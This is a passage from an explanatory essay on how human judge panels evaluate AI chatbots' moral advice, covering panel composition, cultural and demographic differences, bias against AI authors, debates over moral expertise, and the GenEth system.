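- Meincke and colleagues used letters that the New York Times had published after their model's release. They point out that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with at least some of the letters in the other study, so the model may have seen Appiah's answers.
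- Dillion's judges rated qualities such as moral correctness and trustworthiness, while the Wharton judges rated usefulness.
- With 900 judges, a study can detect a small lead that one with 100 would miss.

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) give some support to the style explanation in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They took five questions from each of ten newspaper columns, including The Ethicist, and had GPT-4 answer in its default style. Judges perceived its advice as better than the columnists'. Each judge saw only one question, so no judge's habits could influence the result ten times. But most of these columnists were not Appiah, and something other than style may explain GPT-4's lead.

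The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the whole approach. In the Scientific American article *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he called it "wrongheaded" to assume that crowd workers casually evaluating a dilemma are more reliable than Appiah. The times in the Wharton study partly support him. The workers who chose between answers took a median of 29 minutes for about ten dilemmas, or roughly three minutes to read each letter and some 650 words of advice and then decide. The experts took more care, at 39 minutes, but still did not give the dilemmas the long thought that Marcus credits Appiah with.

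### The mixing formula

How far a change of judges moves the result depends on two things: how much the groups disagree and how much of the panel each group makes up. If every judge either approves or disapproves of the machine, the panel's approval rate is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where each w is a group's share of the panel, each a is the proportion of that group who approve, and the shares add up to 1.

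Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to move her father into a care home against his wishes, and 70 per cent of younger judges and 40 per cent of older judges approve. The chatbot passes if at least half of the panel approves. On a panel with 60 younger and 40 older judges, the approval rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, so it passes. With 30 younger and 70 older judges, the rate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49, so it fails, although only the mix of judges has changed. The chatbot fails whenever younger judges make up less than a third of the panel.

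Under this formula, a panel's rate always lies between the rates of its most and least favourable groups, so changing the groups' shares can reverse the verdict only if the pass mark also lies between those two rates. All three Wharton pools chose GPT-4 more than half the time, so GPT-4 keeps its majority in any mixture of them. If the pass mark were 55 per cent, a panel of workers and students would pass GPT-4 only if the workers made at least 42 per cent of the choices.

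When judges come from two groups, the result changes by the change in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups. If men and women differ by ten points, raising the women's share from 50 to 60 per cent moves the result by one point. A small imbalance in a panel therefore matters only if the result is close or the groups are far apart. Replacing a panel of one group with a panel of the other moves the result by the whole gap.

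Researchers can also use the formula to correct a panel's results after collecting them. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited roughly equal numbers of people from each of 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain, then weighted the results by each group's share in the census, a method pollsters call post-stratification. This method cannot supply the opinions of a group that nobody recruited, and it can mislead if the members of a group who sign up for paid surveys differ from those who don't. The formula also assumes that a group's approval rate stays the same when its share changes, which may not hold if the judges talk to one another.

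### Differences between countries

The largest body of evidence on national differences comes from the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The visitors said what a machine should do, as a panel writing an answer key would, and did not judge any machine's answers.

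The researchers measured nine preferences, each as a difference in the probability of being spared. The probability was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, for example. They then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their preferences and found three clusters:

- a Western one, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern one, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia;
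- a Southern one, with Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets and a stronger preference for saving women.

These clusters are easy to over-interpret. The researchers put the nine preferences on a common scale before grouping the countries, so a preference that barely varied between countries counted as much as one that varied a lot. The clusters show which countries resemble each other, but not how far apart they are. Most differences between countries were in the strength of a preference, not its direction. The visitors also chose to take part and needed an internet connection.

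National differences matter more when researchers merge all these people's answers into one standard. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) put similar crashes to 52 models, most of them now several generations old, and measured the same nine preferences. They scored each model by its distance from the worldwide human averages (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), so a score of 0 would be an exact match. The closest model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, scored 0.6, and two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family scored about 2.0.

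The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so the shares in the mixing formula depended largely on how many people from each country visited a website. A model that gave age as little weight as many people in the Eastern cluster do would score lower for it.

A model would also lose marks for following German guidance. In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age. This rule seems to require a model to ignore age, sex, fitness and social status. If a model did so and matched the human averages perfectly on the other five preferences, its distance from those averages would be √(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.6, using the rounded figures that bin Ahmad and Takemoto give. It would therefore score no better than GPT-4 when judged by the website's visitors, but far better than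 GPT-4 when judged by the commission.

### Age, politics, religion and sex

Almost half a million visitors to the Moral Machine also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics shifted any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, and none reversed one. Men favoured female characters, but by 0.06 less than women did. People who were one standard deviation more religious had a 0.09 stronger preference for humans over pets. Awad and colleagues call such variations theoretically important but not essential for policymakers.

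Larger differences appear when people judge chatbots. Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people hold the same conversation with two unnamed models at once and say which was better, then used these choices to rank 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

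Ranks exaggerate such differences. Many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. Petrova and colleagues also work for Prolific, which sells access to raters and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that raters' identities matter. Still, imprecise scores would also affect the rankings by ethnicity and politics, so imprecision probably doesn't explain why age stands out.

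More importantly for a moral test, these ranks are based on which model the judges preferred overall. The judges also compared the models on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", but declared a tie 65 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent when choosing an overall winner. They had chosen their own topics, and most conversations apparently gave them little reason to think one model more ethical than the other. The age differences in overall preference might therefore reflect opinions about tone or helpfulness rather than moral judgement.

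Studies of harmful content come closer to it. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, both to themselves and to others. The difference was nearly the same after the researchers left out 350 items with sexual or gender-related content, so it wasn't confined to pictures that might make women feel targeted. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi et al., 2025) found a weak but statistically significant difference between age groups in how harmful people considered such images.

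There is less evidence on religion. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses a dataset whose creators found that religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most statistically significant effects on raters' toxicity scores. Those effects may have been small, since even a tiny effect can be highly significant in a large dataset.

### Differences between individuals

Knowing which groups judges belong to tells you little about how strict they will be. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed eight datasets in which people from several countries had rated content for safety, offensiveness or similar qualities. Half of the datasets contain AI output, and half contain text or topics that did not come from an AI. Some raters are stricter than others whatever they are rating, and the paper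 estimated how much of this variation their backgrounds explain. Demographic characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity accounted for about 5 per cent of it on average, as did the rater's cultural zone, a grouping of countries by their answers to the World Values Survey.

The figure for cultural zones ranged from 0.4 per cent to 18 per cent. The 18 per cent comes from a dataset in which raters from each culture saw their own set of AI-generated images, so some of the apparent difference between cultures may come from the images.

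Other work has reached similar conclusions. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant association between raters' backgrounds and their ratings. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis of eight other datasets in which age, sex, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that group effects depend on the task and warns against inferring an individual's judgements from a group's.

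Even judges in a small, select pool can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated the same AI responses, and the strictest and most lenient were 1.25 standard deviations apart. On one factor, the strictest gave 92 per cent of the responses a score of 2, while the most lenient spread their scores over 3, 4 and 5. By the same measure, the Wharton students and the online workers were about half a standard deviation apart. The tasks and scales differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the choice between two qualified experts can matter more than the choice between two pools.

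Some reported group differences may actually be differences between individuals. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed two datasets of offensive and hateful comments written by people. Once they allowed for each rater's personal strictness, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect of its own. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues think this may be because it did not allow for individual raters. This is the problem of repeated choices again. If the only two pastors on a panel happen to be lenient and each rates a hundred answers, the data will seem to contain two hundred independent pieces of evidence that pastors are lenient. The reanalysis could have missed weak effects, however, because its method deliberately shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero.

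The choice of pool matters, even with a large panel. Small panels are unreliable because individual judges differ. If 55 per cent of a pool would approve of a machine and the pass mark is 50 per cent, a random panel of 50 judges will fail it about one time in five. A random panel of 1,000 will almost never fail it, because the strict and lenient judges cancel out. But if the pool as a whole is strict, adding more judges from it will not make the verdict more lenient.

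Group membership can also change a panel's verdict when it explains only 5 per cent of the variation in how strict the judges are. Suppose a pool consists of two equally large groups and strictness follows a bell curve. The groups' averages are then about 0.45 standard deviations apart. If exactly half of the whole pool would approve of a machine, about 59 per cent of the more lenient group would approve of it, but only 41 per cent of the stricter group. A large panel would therefore pass the machine if its judges came from the more lenient group and fail it if they came from the stricter one.

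Averages also hide disagreements about particular cases, since a group can be stricter on some and laxer on others. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by their values and looked for items that exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. These made up about 10 per cent of most datasets, and 13 or 14 per cent of the two that consist of chatbot conversations and AI-generated images. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from countries with secular values found it harmful, but all five from countries with traditional values did. With so few raters per item, some of these cases must be due to chance. Under a stricter definition, the overall figure falls to about 3 per cent.

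The data Maurer and colleagues studied showed a similar pattern for age. The number of hateful words in a comment affected older raters' ratings more than younger raters', though older raters were not generally stricter about offensive comments. Young and old judges might therefore agree about a chatbot when the conversation is polite but disagree when someone asks it to explain a slur.

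## Why do different groups judge the same machine differently?

Suppose a chatbot advises a nurse to report a colleague who has been stealing painkillers, and four judges all mark it down:

- Ana thinks that loyalty to a colleague comes before hospital rules. Her moral values differ from those of a judge who would approve.
- Ben has believed for years that hospitals persecute their staff. When the chatbot sides with the management, he concludes that it is biased. He judges the machine by whether it agrees with what he already believed.
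- Carla thinks chatbots are cold and careless, so she expects bad advice from all of them. Her low mark comes from her attitude to AI.
- Dev would take this advice from almost any person, but not from a machine, because it isn't one of us. He treats the machine as an outsider to the human group.

Groups can reach different verdicts because they differ in their values, their beliefs and their attitudes to AI, and the marks alone don't show which of these causes produced them. Every human judge belongs to the human group, so Dev's reaction would lower the machine's marks by a similar amount on any panel, unless some groups care more than others about the line between people and machines. This reaction matters most when judges compare the machine with a human.

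### Different moral values

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies (with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance) with 2,604 people in Britain. In the first, participants judged some dilemmas before they saw any advice. When the death was a side effect of saving others, as in redirecting poisonous gas from a hospital room with six patients into a room with one, 70 per cent favoured the sacrifice and 18 per cent opposed it. When the killing was the means of saving others, as in smothering a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding with it, 42 per cent were in favour and 46 per cent against.

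Most panels from this population would therefore approve of a chatbot that recommended redirecting the gas, but opinion would split almost evenly on one that recommended smothering the baby.

Participants trusted an adviser much more if they agreed with its advice. In the dilemmas about killing, they also placed more trust in advisers who rejected the sacrifice, even after Myers and Everett allowed for whether each participant agreed. Some people who would have smothered the baby themselves may have been uneasy about an adviser who recommended it. This extra distrust of utilitarian advice, which favours whatever does the most good overall, did not appear in gentler dilemmas, such as whether to spend a week building houses for strangers or keeping a lonely mother company after an operation.

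The studies show how a difference in values would lead people to judge the same machine differently. They did not compare groups, so they do not show which groups have different values.

### Agreement with prior beliefs

Ben lets his opinion of the advice decide his opinion of the adviser, which may be a mistake. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, looked for this tendency in three preregistered experiments with 804 people. The AI in their experiments searched an organisation's records for unusual patterns. It was not a chatbot and gave no moral opinions. It might report that a loan manager had turned down an unusual number of same-sex couples, which suits liberal intuitions, or that a judge had sided unusually often with people suing companies over pollution, which suits conservative ones. Participants said whether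 somebody should investigate the person, whether they trusted the AI's judgement and whether the AI was being fair.

In the first experiment, 201 people saw two scenarios each, and only one of the three ratings, willingness to investigate, clearly depended on whether the finding suited the participant's politics. In the second, 301 people saw one scenario each, and all three ratings depended on it. Most participants leaned left, and liberal findings got more support overall. In the first experiment, this advantage was about 0.6 standard deviations for a participant with average politics and roughly half that for someone one standard deviation further to the right.

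In the third experiment, Liu and Moore asked 302 people about their attitudes to LGBTQ+ rights and environmental protection, not just their general politics. They also asked whether the accused person should be suspended. The effect appeared again for willingness to act and for fairness, but for trust it appeared only in connection with LGBTQ+ rights. Liu and Moore had predicted that conservatives would be more affected than liberals by whether a finding suited them, but liberals were more affected in the first two experiments.

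The results on willingness to act are the most consistent but the hardest to interpret. Someone who thinks that turning away gay couples is worse than favouring the victims of pollution has a moral reason to want the first investigated and not the second. That would be a difference in values, like Ana's. The ratings of trust and fairness are better evidence that people judge the source by its conclusions, but the effect on those ratings was smaller and less consistent. The experiments also had no human analyst reporting the same patterns, so people may treat human sources the same way.

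### Attitudes to AI

Researchers can test whether people mark down a machine for being a machine by giving everyone the same advice and changing only who it is said to come from. Myers and Everett did this in two of their studies, with 1,008 and 1,030 participants, telling some people that the advice came from a human expert and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it in future, and would put more blame on somebody who followed its advice. The difference in trust remained after the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice.

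Participants who agreed with the AI were also less confident that they would agree next time than participants who agreed with the human. They seem to have seen good advice from a machine as partly luck. Participants also expected machines to be more utilitarian than people, which may explain why, in the dilemmas about killing, utilitarian advice reduced trust in the AI less than trust in a human.

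The reluctance is much stronger before people have read any advice. The 219 people to whom Meincke and colleagues showed only the letters to The Ethicist preferred an AI such as ChatGPT to a human expert in 27 per cent of cases, against 47 per cent for the workers who had read both labelled answers. Reading the advice probably explains much of this gap, but the groups also answered different questions, since the first group said whom they would rather ask and the workers said which answer was more useful.

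Attitudes to AI may affect what people say about an adviser more than how much its advice influences them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. A language model had written all the advice, but some participants were told it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, yet the advice changed their minds equally whichever source was named.

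In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found something similar outside the laboratory. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then had to decide how to divide the deaths in an imaginary war between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the civilians would kill the fewest people, about four million, while sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about six million.

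The assistant first advised the cadets to minimise total deaths. Of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of these 30 changed their answer again. The robot and human assistants had almost the same influence, but the cadets wrote about them differently. One said of the robot: "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." One cadet called the human assistant an idiot, but nobody doubted that he was capable of moral reasoning.

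The similarity of the two results is weaker evidence than it looks. With so few cadets, the study could easily have missed a difference of 25 percentage points. All the cadets also heard the two pieces of advice in the same order. And because no group reconsidered its answer without advice, some cadets may have changed their minds only because they had a second chance to answer.

These attitudes can make groups disagree only if they are more common in some groups than in others. Liu and Moore found weak evidence of this in two of their three experiments, where more conservative participants were slightly less positive about AI's benefits (correlations of about −0.13). A conservative panel might therefore judge a machine a little less favourably whatever it said, but a correlation this small would not change the verdict much.

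### Agreement and the suspected author

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked their judges to guess who had written each answer, then compared the guesses with the judges' opinions of the answers.

The material came from 60 scenarios that psychologists have used for two decades. Some had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, or "personal" ones, such as pushing somebody off a bridge to stop it. Thirty people answered each scenario with a yes or no and a written justification. The researchers also ran two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, 30 times on every scenario. GPT-4 had already superseded both by the time of the experiment in early 2024.

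The judges were 230 new people, nine in ten from Britain and the rest from the United States. Each read about 46 answers, roughly half written by an AI. For each answer, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the decision and the justification. They earned a small bonus for guessing the author correctly.

The judges guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time when the AI was davinci-002 and 71 per cent when it was davinci-003. Long answers without typos or the word "I" made them suspect a machine. A third group read davinci-002's answers after GPT-3.5 had shortened them and added a few spelling mistakes. These judges guessed less accurately, but still better than chance.

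When the answers were sorted by who had actually written them, judges showed no general preference for those by humans. They agreed more with people in the scenarios without moral stakes and more with the AI in the personal dilemmas, although the second difference was significant only for davinci-003. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the AI may have seemed more reasoned in these hard cases. A simpler explanation is that fewer of the AI's answers may have conflicted with the judges' moral values. Davinci-003 rejected the sacrifice in personal dilemmas more often than the human writers did, and these are the sacrifices that people find hardest to accept.

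In all three kinds of scenario, judges agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whether a person or an AI had written them. When the researchers looked at the two models separately, the gap in the personal dilemmas was significant for davinci-002 but not for davinci-003.

### Which comes first, the suspicion or the disagreement?

The judges may have suspected a machine because they disagreed with an answer. A judge who finds an answer repugnant might decide that no human could have written it. Suspicion therefore may not be why the judges marked answers down.

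Such a judge can produce the whole effect even if her belief about who wrote an answer never influences whether she agrees with it. Suppose she agrees with 60 of 100 answers purely on their merits, then guesses "AI" for 45 per cent of the answers she agrees with and 60 per cent of those she doesn't. She will have agreed with 27 of the 51 answers she attributed to an AI (53 per cent) and 33 of the 49 she attributed to humans (67 per cent), a gap of 14 percentage points.

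The wording of an answer could also cause both the suspicion and the disagreement. Garcia and colleagues found that words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", were associated with disagreement. In the rewritten answers, judges also took such words as a sign of AI.

The design can separate the effect of the real author from that of the suspected one, because the judges were wrong about a third of the time. It cannot show whether suspicion causes disagreement or disagreement causes suspicion, because the researchers did not assign the judges' suspicions. The rewritten answers don't settle this. The gap between answers attributed to humans and answers attributed to AIs remained when most of the clues in the style had gone, but a judge with fewer clues might rely even more on whether she agreed with an answer to guess who wrote it. None of the experiments was preregistered, and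 Garcia and colleagues say newer models would need new tests.

In their last study, Myers and Everett showed 377 people four unnamed advisers. One always recommended killing one person to save more, and 48.5 per cent of participants picked it as the most likely to be an AI. The adviser who always refused was the most common choice for the most likely human, at 38.2 per cent. People evidently do infer the author from the advice. However, participants' own agreement with an adviser had no clear effect on how human it seemed to them. This is some evidence that utilitarian advice itself makes people suspect an AI, and that they aren't simply attributing any advice they dislike to machines.

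In the experiments where researchers assigned the labels, a participant's disagreement could not change the label, so the results show that belief about the author can also lower the marks. Suspicion therefore probably causes some of the disagreement that Garcia and colleagues found, but nobody knows how much.

### The machine as an outsider

Garcia and colleagues attribute the gap to in-group favouritism. Psychologists have found that people favour members of their own group even when group membership is all they know about them. The labels "human" and "AI" might trigger the same favouritism, particularly in moral matters, where people guard their group's values.

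They offer this as an explanation but did not test it. Carla's belief that chatbots are cold and careless would produce the same results as Dev's feeling that they are not one of us. To tell the two apart, researchers could convince judges that a human and a machine had equally good records and reasoned in the same way, then see whether the judges still preferred the human, but none of these studies did this.

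There is some indirect evidence for favouritism. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work on persuasive writing, such as advertisements, in which AI texts got better marks than human ones. Telling readers who wrote each text narrowed the AI's lead without lowering its marks. The marks for human texts must therefore have risen, which looks more like loyalty to humans than hostility to machines.

Judges can also blame an outsider less than a member of their own group. According to *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), people judge a human as more blameworthy than an AI for the same harmful act, and shift the blame for the AI's act to its designers. A panel comparing the conduct of a machine and a person could therefore judge the machine more leniently, even if the panel would rather take advice from the person.

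A machine's manner may affect how much of an outsider it seems. For *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people to imagine taking a dilemma to a chatbot. Respondents who found chatbots more human-like or more alive also saw more agency in them, meaning that chatbots acted independently and on their own intentions. Those who saw more agency thought chatbots more capable of moral judgement. Perceived likeability and intelligence were associated with perceived morality but not with perceived agency. People can apparently think a likeable, intelligent chatbot knows right from wrong without thinking it has intentions.

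This was a single survey, so, like the study by Garcia and colleagues, it can't show which way the effect runs. People who are impressed by a chatbot's morals may come to see it as more human. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports an experiment that supports the more natural order for intelligence, in which the perceived trait affects the moral judgment. Describing an AI as more intelligent made people expect it to be more moral, though not more moral than humans.

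The manner that makes a chatbot seem most moral also depends on the stakes. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people credited a warm chatbot with more moral emotion when little was at stake. In serious cases, they saw more moral agency in one that seemed competent. A test with more serious scenarios could therefore reverse the ranking of the same two chatbots.

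### Prejudice or good sense?

An organiser should try to remove these effects if they are biases, but if they are reasons, removing them would discard part of the judges' moral opinion. Differences in values are the clearest example of such reasons. Ana has considered the advice and thinks it is wrong, and a panel is meant to report judgments like hers.

Ben's case is less clear because, as Liu and Moore point out, it can be rational to judge a source by whether it agrees with you. Suppose a judge is 90 per cent sure that the nurse should report her colleague. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be good, meaning right nine times in ten, or useless, meaning right half the time. If it answers "report him", her probability that it is good should rise from 50 to 62 per cent. If it answers "keep quiet", that probability should fall to 26 per cent. A judge who is 90 per cent sure of the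 opposite should draw the opposite conclusions from the same answers, and neither judge has reasoned wrongly.

But the judge who hears "keep quiet" should also become less sure of her own view. On these figures, her confidence that the nurse should report the theft should drop from 90 to 79 per cent. If she rates the chatbot lower but stays as certain as before, she is protecting her opinion. Liu and Moore did not measure whether their participants' own views changed, so their results could mean that participants were updating reasonably or that they were protecting their opinions.

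One view is that distrust of machines is prejudice. Identical advice is equally good whoever wrote it, so a judge who marks it down because it is labelled as a machine's has made an error. The stereotype that machines are utilitarian is also unreliable. The GPT-3.5 models in the study by Garcia and colleagues were no more utilitarian than people, but *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A judge who expects utilitarian advice from every machine will therefore judge some of them unfairly.

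The other answer is that people are right to care who gives them moral advice. Landes and colleagues distinguish between accepting a conclusion because an adviser's reasons convince you and accepting it because the adviser said so. Many philosophers think deferring to an adviser is a poor way to form moral beliefs even when the adviser is human, partly because you don't come to understand the issue yourself. Landes and colleagues think it is worse to defer to a language model because, they argue, its output does not come from any concern for truth or other values. A friend who tells the nurse to report her colleague may also have to face the nurse if it goes badly. The cadets made a similar distinction when they accepted a robot's information but not its morals. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice".

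The second answer gives people a good reason to trust a machine less, because trust depends partly on what they expect an adviser to say next time and why. It therefore justifies much of what Myers and Everett measured. It does little to justify thinking the same argument is worse when a machine makes it, since people can read and assess the argument themselves. Garcia and colleagues asked about agreement, so any part of the gap they found that comes from suspicion looks like prejudice.

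Even the distrust may be less principled than this defence suggests. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, a model that had earlier given participants inappropriate advice later changed their minds as much as one that had given sensible advice. In a third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. People with a considered view about who may advise them would presumably pay more attention to an adviser's record and reasons. A view can still be correct, though, even if the people who hold it don't live by it.

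Dev's preference for his own kind is the hardest to defend as a measure of quality, because it doesn't depend on anything the machine does. He could say that he isn't measuring quality, and that a community might reserve moral guidance for its members, just as many countries allow only citizens to sit on a jury even if some foreigners would judge better. That could justify not giving a chatbot the job of advising nurses, but it wouldn't show that its advice to this nurse was wrong.

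## Should the judges be experts in ethics?

A hospital that wanted a second opinion on the chatbot's advice about the stolen painkillers would probably ask an ethicist rather than Ana, Ben, Carla or Dev. The obvious way to make a panel more reliable at detecting moral competence is to fill it with people who study morality for a living. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether this would work.

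### Singer's case for experts

The philosopher C. D. Broad held that telling people what they ought to do was "no part of the professional business" of moral philosophers. Peter Singer attacked this view in his 1972 article *Moral Experts*, as he recalled in a lecture (Singer, 2024).

The argument, which Singer reprinted in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, is that moral judgement takes difficult work, not that philosophers have a special sense of right and wrong. Someone who wonders whether to eat meat has to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position, and watch for the bias that comes from wanting to eat meat. A person who knows the concepts and arguments, and has "ample time to gather information and think about it", should therefore reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who lacks both the knowledge and the time.

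Singer later listed criteria for moral expertise, which Pierson and Gibert read to their guest in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. By his criteria, a moral expert reasons without fallacies and notices other people's, understands moral concepts, knows the major ethical theories, is reasonably well informed about the facts, and has time to reflect. An organiser could check all of this without knowing any moral answers, which she could not do with Hume's freedom from prejudice. But she would still need a reason to think that people who meet the criteria are right more often.

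### Who checks the experts?

The guest, Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath, doubts it. She points out that any undergraduate who has paid attention in an introductory course would satisfy Singer's list. Philosophy professors would too, but they disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so some of them must be wrong.

Experts disagree in every field, so disagreement alone need not rule out moral expertise. McGrath's main worry is that ethics has no independent check on who is reliable. We can check a weather forecaster by going outside and a cobbler by wearing the shoes. But if Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, give opposite answers, we can only decide between them by using our own moral judgement. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, draw the same contrast with dermatology, where a biopsy can settle a disagreement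 about a mole.

They take a related point from the philosopher Michael Cholbi, that even if everyone agreed on what moral expertise was, it would be unclear how to tell who had it. An organiser who can see which ethicists judge the nurse's case well already knows how to judge it and hardly needs them. If her own moral judgement is poor, she will choose ethicists who share her mistakes. Navigation is different, as Pierson says, because somebody with a terrible sense of direction can still recognise a good navigator by whether the two of them arrive or get lost.

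McGrath believes that moral questions have correct answers and that some people may well be better than others at finding them. She doubts whether anyone can identify these people, but she thinks ethics differs from other fields in this respect only by degree. For example, if you and a friend have often disagreed about moral questions, and you have usually come round to her view after thinking it over, you have some reason to trust her on the next one.

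Pierson asked whether the same method would favour a whole school of thought, since utilitarians were early supporters of women's rights, prison reform and the protection of animals. McGrath agreed that such a record would count in their favour, but said one would have to compare it with the Kantians'. The method is useful but slow, and it works best for judges who died at least a century ago. It also scores people by the moral opinions that later prevailed, so it assumes that those opinions are right.

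It is easier to identify people who are likely to be wrong than to identify experts. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, describes how McGrath conceded to another philosopher, Nathan King, that abolitionists had good reason to distrust their opponents' moral judgement, because so many of those opponents had money in the slave trade. Nobody needed an independent check on the morality of slavery to see this, since financial interests distort people's opinions about many things that can be checked. An organiser can apply the same reasoning by excluding judges who stand to gain from the result or whose opinions rest on false information. This still leaves a very large pool of judges, most of whom are not ethicists.

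Other philosophers defend the experts more directly. Niv (2021) argues in *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* that someone who understands a moral problem better should, other things being equal, also judge it better. Niv therefore finds it inconsistent to hold, as is usual, that philosophers understand moral problems better than other people but don't judge them any better. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, rejects the objections to moral expertise based on disagreement and on the difficulty of identifying experts. But Archard also thinks philosophers should not want other people to defer to them, for reasons of autonomy and democracy.

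Niv's argument seems right about many ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a person whom a decision will harm, but it doesn't help much where ethicists are split. If they divide evenly over whether the nurse should report her colleague, an ethicist picked at random has only an even chance of being right. The public could still do worse, as it would if four out of five laypeople had the wrong answer, but nobody can tell whether this is so without knowing the right one.

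McGrath is mostly concerned with deference, as when a man gives up meat only because his wife says it is wrong. A panel's organiser doesn't have to defer to the ethicists in this way, because they can give their reasons. If one of them says that the chatbot left out the patients who went without painkillers, the organiser can check this by rereading the answer.

### How GenEth learns from ethicists

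The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have gone furthest in giving ethicists the deciding role. Their early system MedEthEx advised on medical dilemmas, such as what to do when a patient refuses treatment. As Schuster and Kilov describe it, a medical ethicist rated how strongly each option engaged four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and said which option was right. The program then searched for a rule that fit all her verdicts. It needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

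Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to other subjects. One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist decides which duties matter in a situation and scores how far each action satisfies or violates them. These are the scores for two situations:

| Situation and action | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
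|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers round an object into a clear lane: car takes control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Driver steers round an object into a clear lane: car leaves it to the driver | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Driver drifts in and out of lane: car takes control | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Driver drifts in and out of lane: car leaves it to the driver | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the case of the driver who steers round an object, the ethicist says the car should leave him alone. GenEth subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's, which gives (0, 0, 2). It starts with a rule so loose that every action counts as preferable to every other, then tightens the rule until the wrong choice no longer satisfies it. Under the resulting rule, one action is preferable to another if it scores no more than one point lower on autonomy.

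This rule fails for the drifting driver. The ethicist wants the car to take over, which gains two points for staying in lane but loses two for autonomy, a difference of (0, 2, −2). GenEth therefore adds an alternative, so that an action is preferable if it gains at least one point on staying in lane, or if it loses no more than one point on either staying in lane or autonomy. The revised rule gives the ethicist's answer in both situations. After six driving cases, the rule has five such alternatives, one of which allows a driver to speed if he is taking a passenger to hospital.

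The ethicist supplies all the moral content by choosing the duties, the scores and the verdicts. GenEth checks that her verdicts are consistent. If she gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction, and she has to name another difference between the cases or use a finer scale.

### The Ethical Turing Test

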